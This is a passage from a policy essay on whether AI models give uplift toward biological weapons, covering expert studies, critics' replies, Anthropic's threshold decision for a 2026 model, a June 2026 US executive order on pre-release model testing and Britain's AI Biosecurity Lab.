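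Some evidence suggests that experts do gain. Wiblin, who interviewed Moulange for 80,000 Hours in January 2026, summarizes Anthropic research in which PhD-level biologists became meaningfully better at weapons-relevant tasks with AI help. The effect grew with each new generation of models. The two results are compatible. If practical skill is what beginners lack, a chatbot's advice will most help people who already have that skill. Fewer people would then pose a danger than many warnings suggest, but they would be the people most able to do harm.

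In September 2026 Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. The decision was partly a precaution. It shows that Anthropic, which knows the model in detail, was unwilling to assume that the risk was low, but it does not show that anyone has built, or could build, a weapon with the model's help.

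Critics reply that information was never the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the George Mason program where Lim earned his doctorate, called producing biological weapons "very complex, very complicated", according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). A member of the National Academies committee that studied AI and biosecurity wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that people often overstate the risks compared with AI's limitations. Both were discussing models weaker than today's, but their point about practical skill does not depend on a particular model, and the trial by Hong and colleagues supports it.

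Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security answered in the same Axios article that policymakers should listen to AI developers about what the next generation of AI may be able to do. Developers know things that outsiders don't, but they also have commercial reasons to make their products sound powerful and to prefer some rules over others. This is an argument for giving independent testers access.

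The other reply is that layered defenses make sense even if the critics are right. CSIS argues that no single measure can deal with threats this varied, and identifies safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical points of control. The argument is most persuasive for disease surveillance and outbreak preparedness, which are worth having in any case. It is weaker for limits on research tools, because if AI gives attackers little help, those limits hinder legitimate scientists and add almost no safety.

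*Converging Risks* suggests that policymakers ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. It often will for a language model on a company's servers, because the company can tighten access later. But nobody can recall a biological design tool once its weights are public. The case for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore strongest for pre-release testing of the riskiest design tools, whose developers currently have the least contact with governments and large AI companies.

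### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which AI developers share advanced models with the federal government before public release, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic & Microsoft CEOs Call for Stricter Laws Against AI Biothreats*. In principle, this is close to what the FAS roundtable wanted, since officials could examine a model before its release rather than two years afterward.

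However, the order does little directly for biology. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published reactions that describe it as "focused on cybersecurity". The reactions are favorable to the order's classified capability tests and its process for deciding which frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) it covers. Agencies could use the same arrangements to test biological knowledge, but they would have to decide to do so. The process would probably not cover a biological design tool from a university laboratory.

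In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, Nitansha Bansal says the order's effect will depend on which tests the government uses, which capabilities prompt a review and what happens when a test reveals a serious risk. The FAS options left the same questions open. The federal government's firmer rules on AIxBio still apply to DNA orders rather than models, through the November 2026 screening policy.

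Britain took a more direct route on October 24, 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments. The lab will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It brings developers into defensive work, where their interests conflict less with the government's than they do over access or release. Lim's warning about cycles of attention also applies to the lab, which will be useful only if the funding continues and the companies stay involved after public interest fades.
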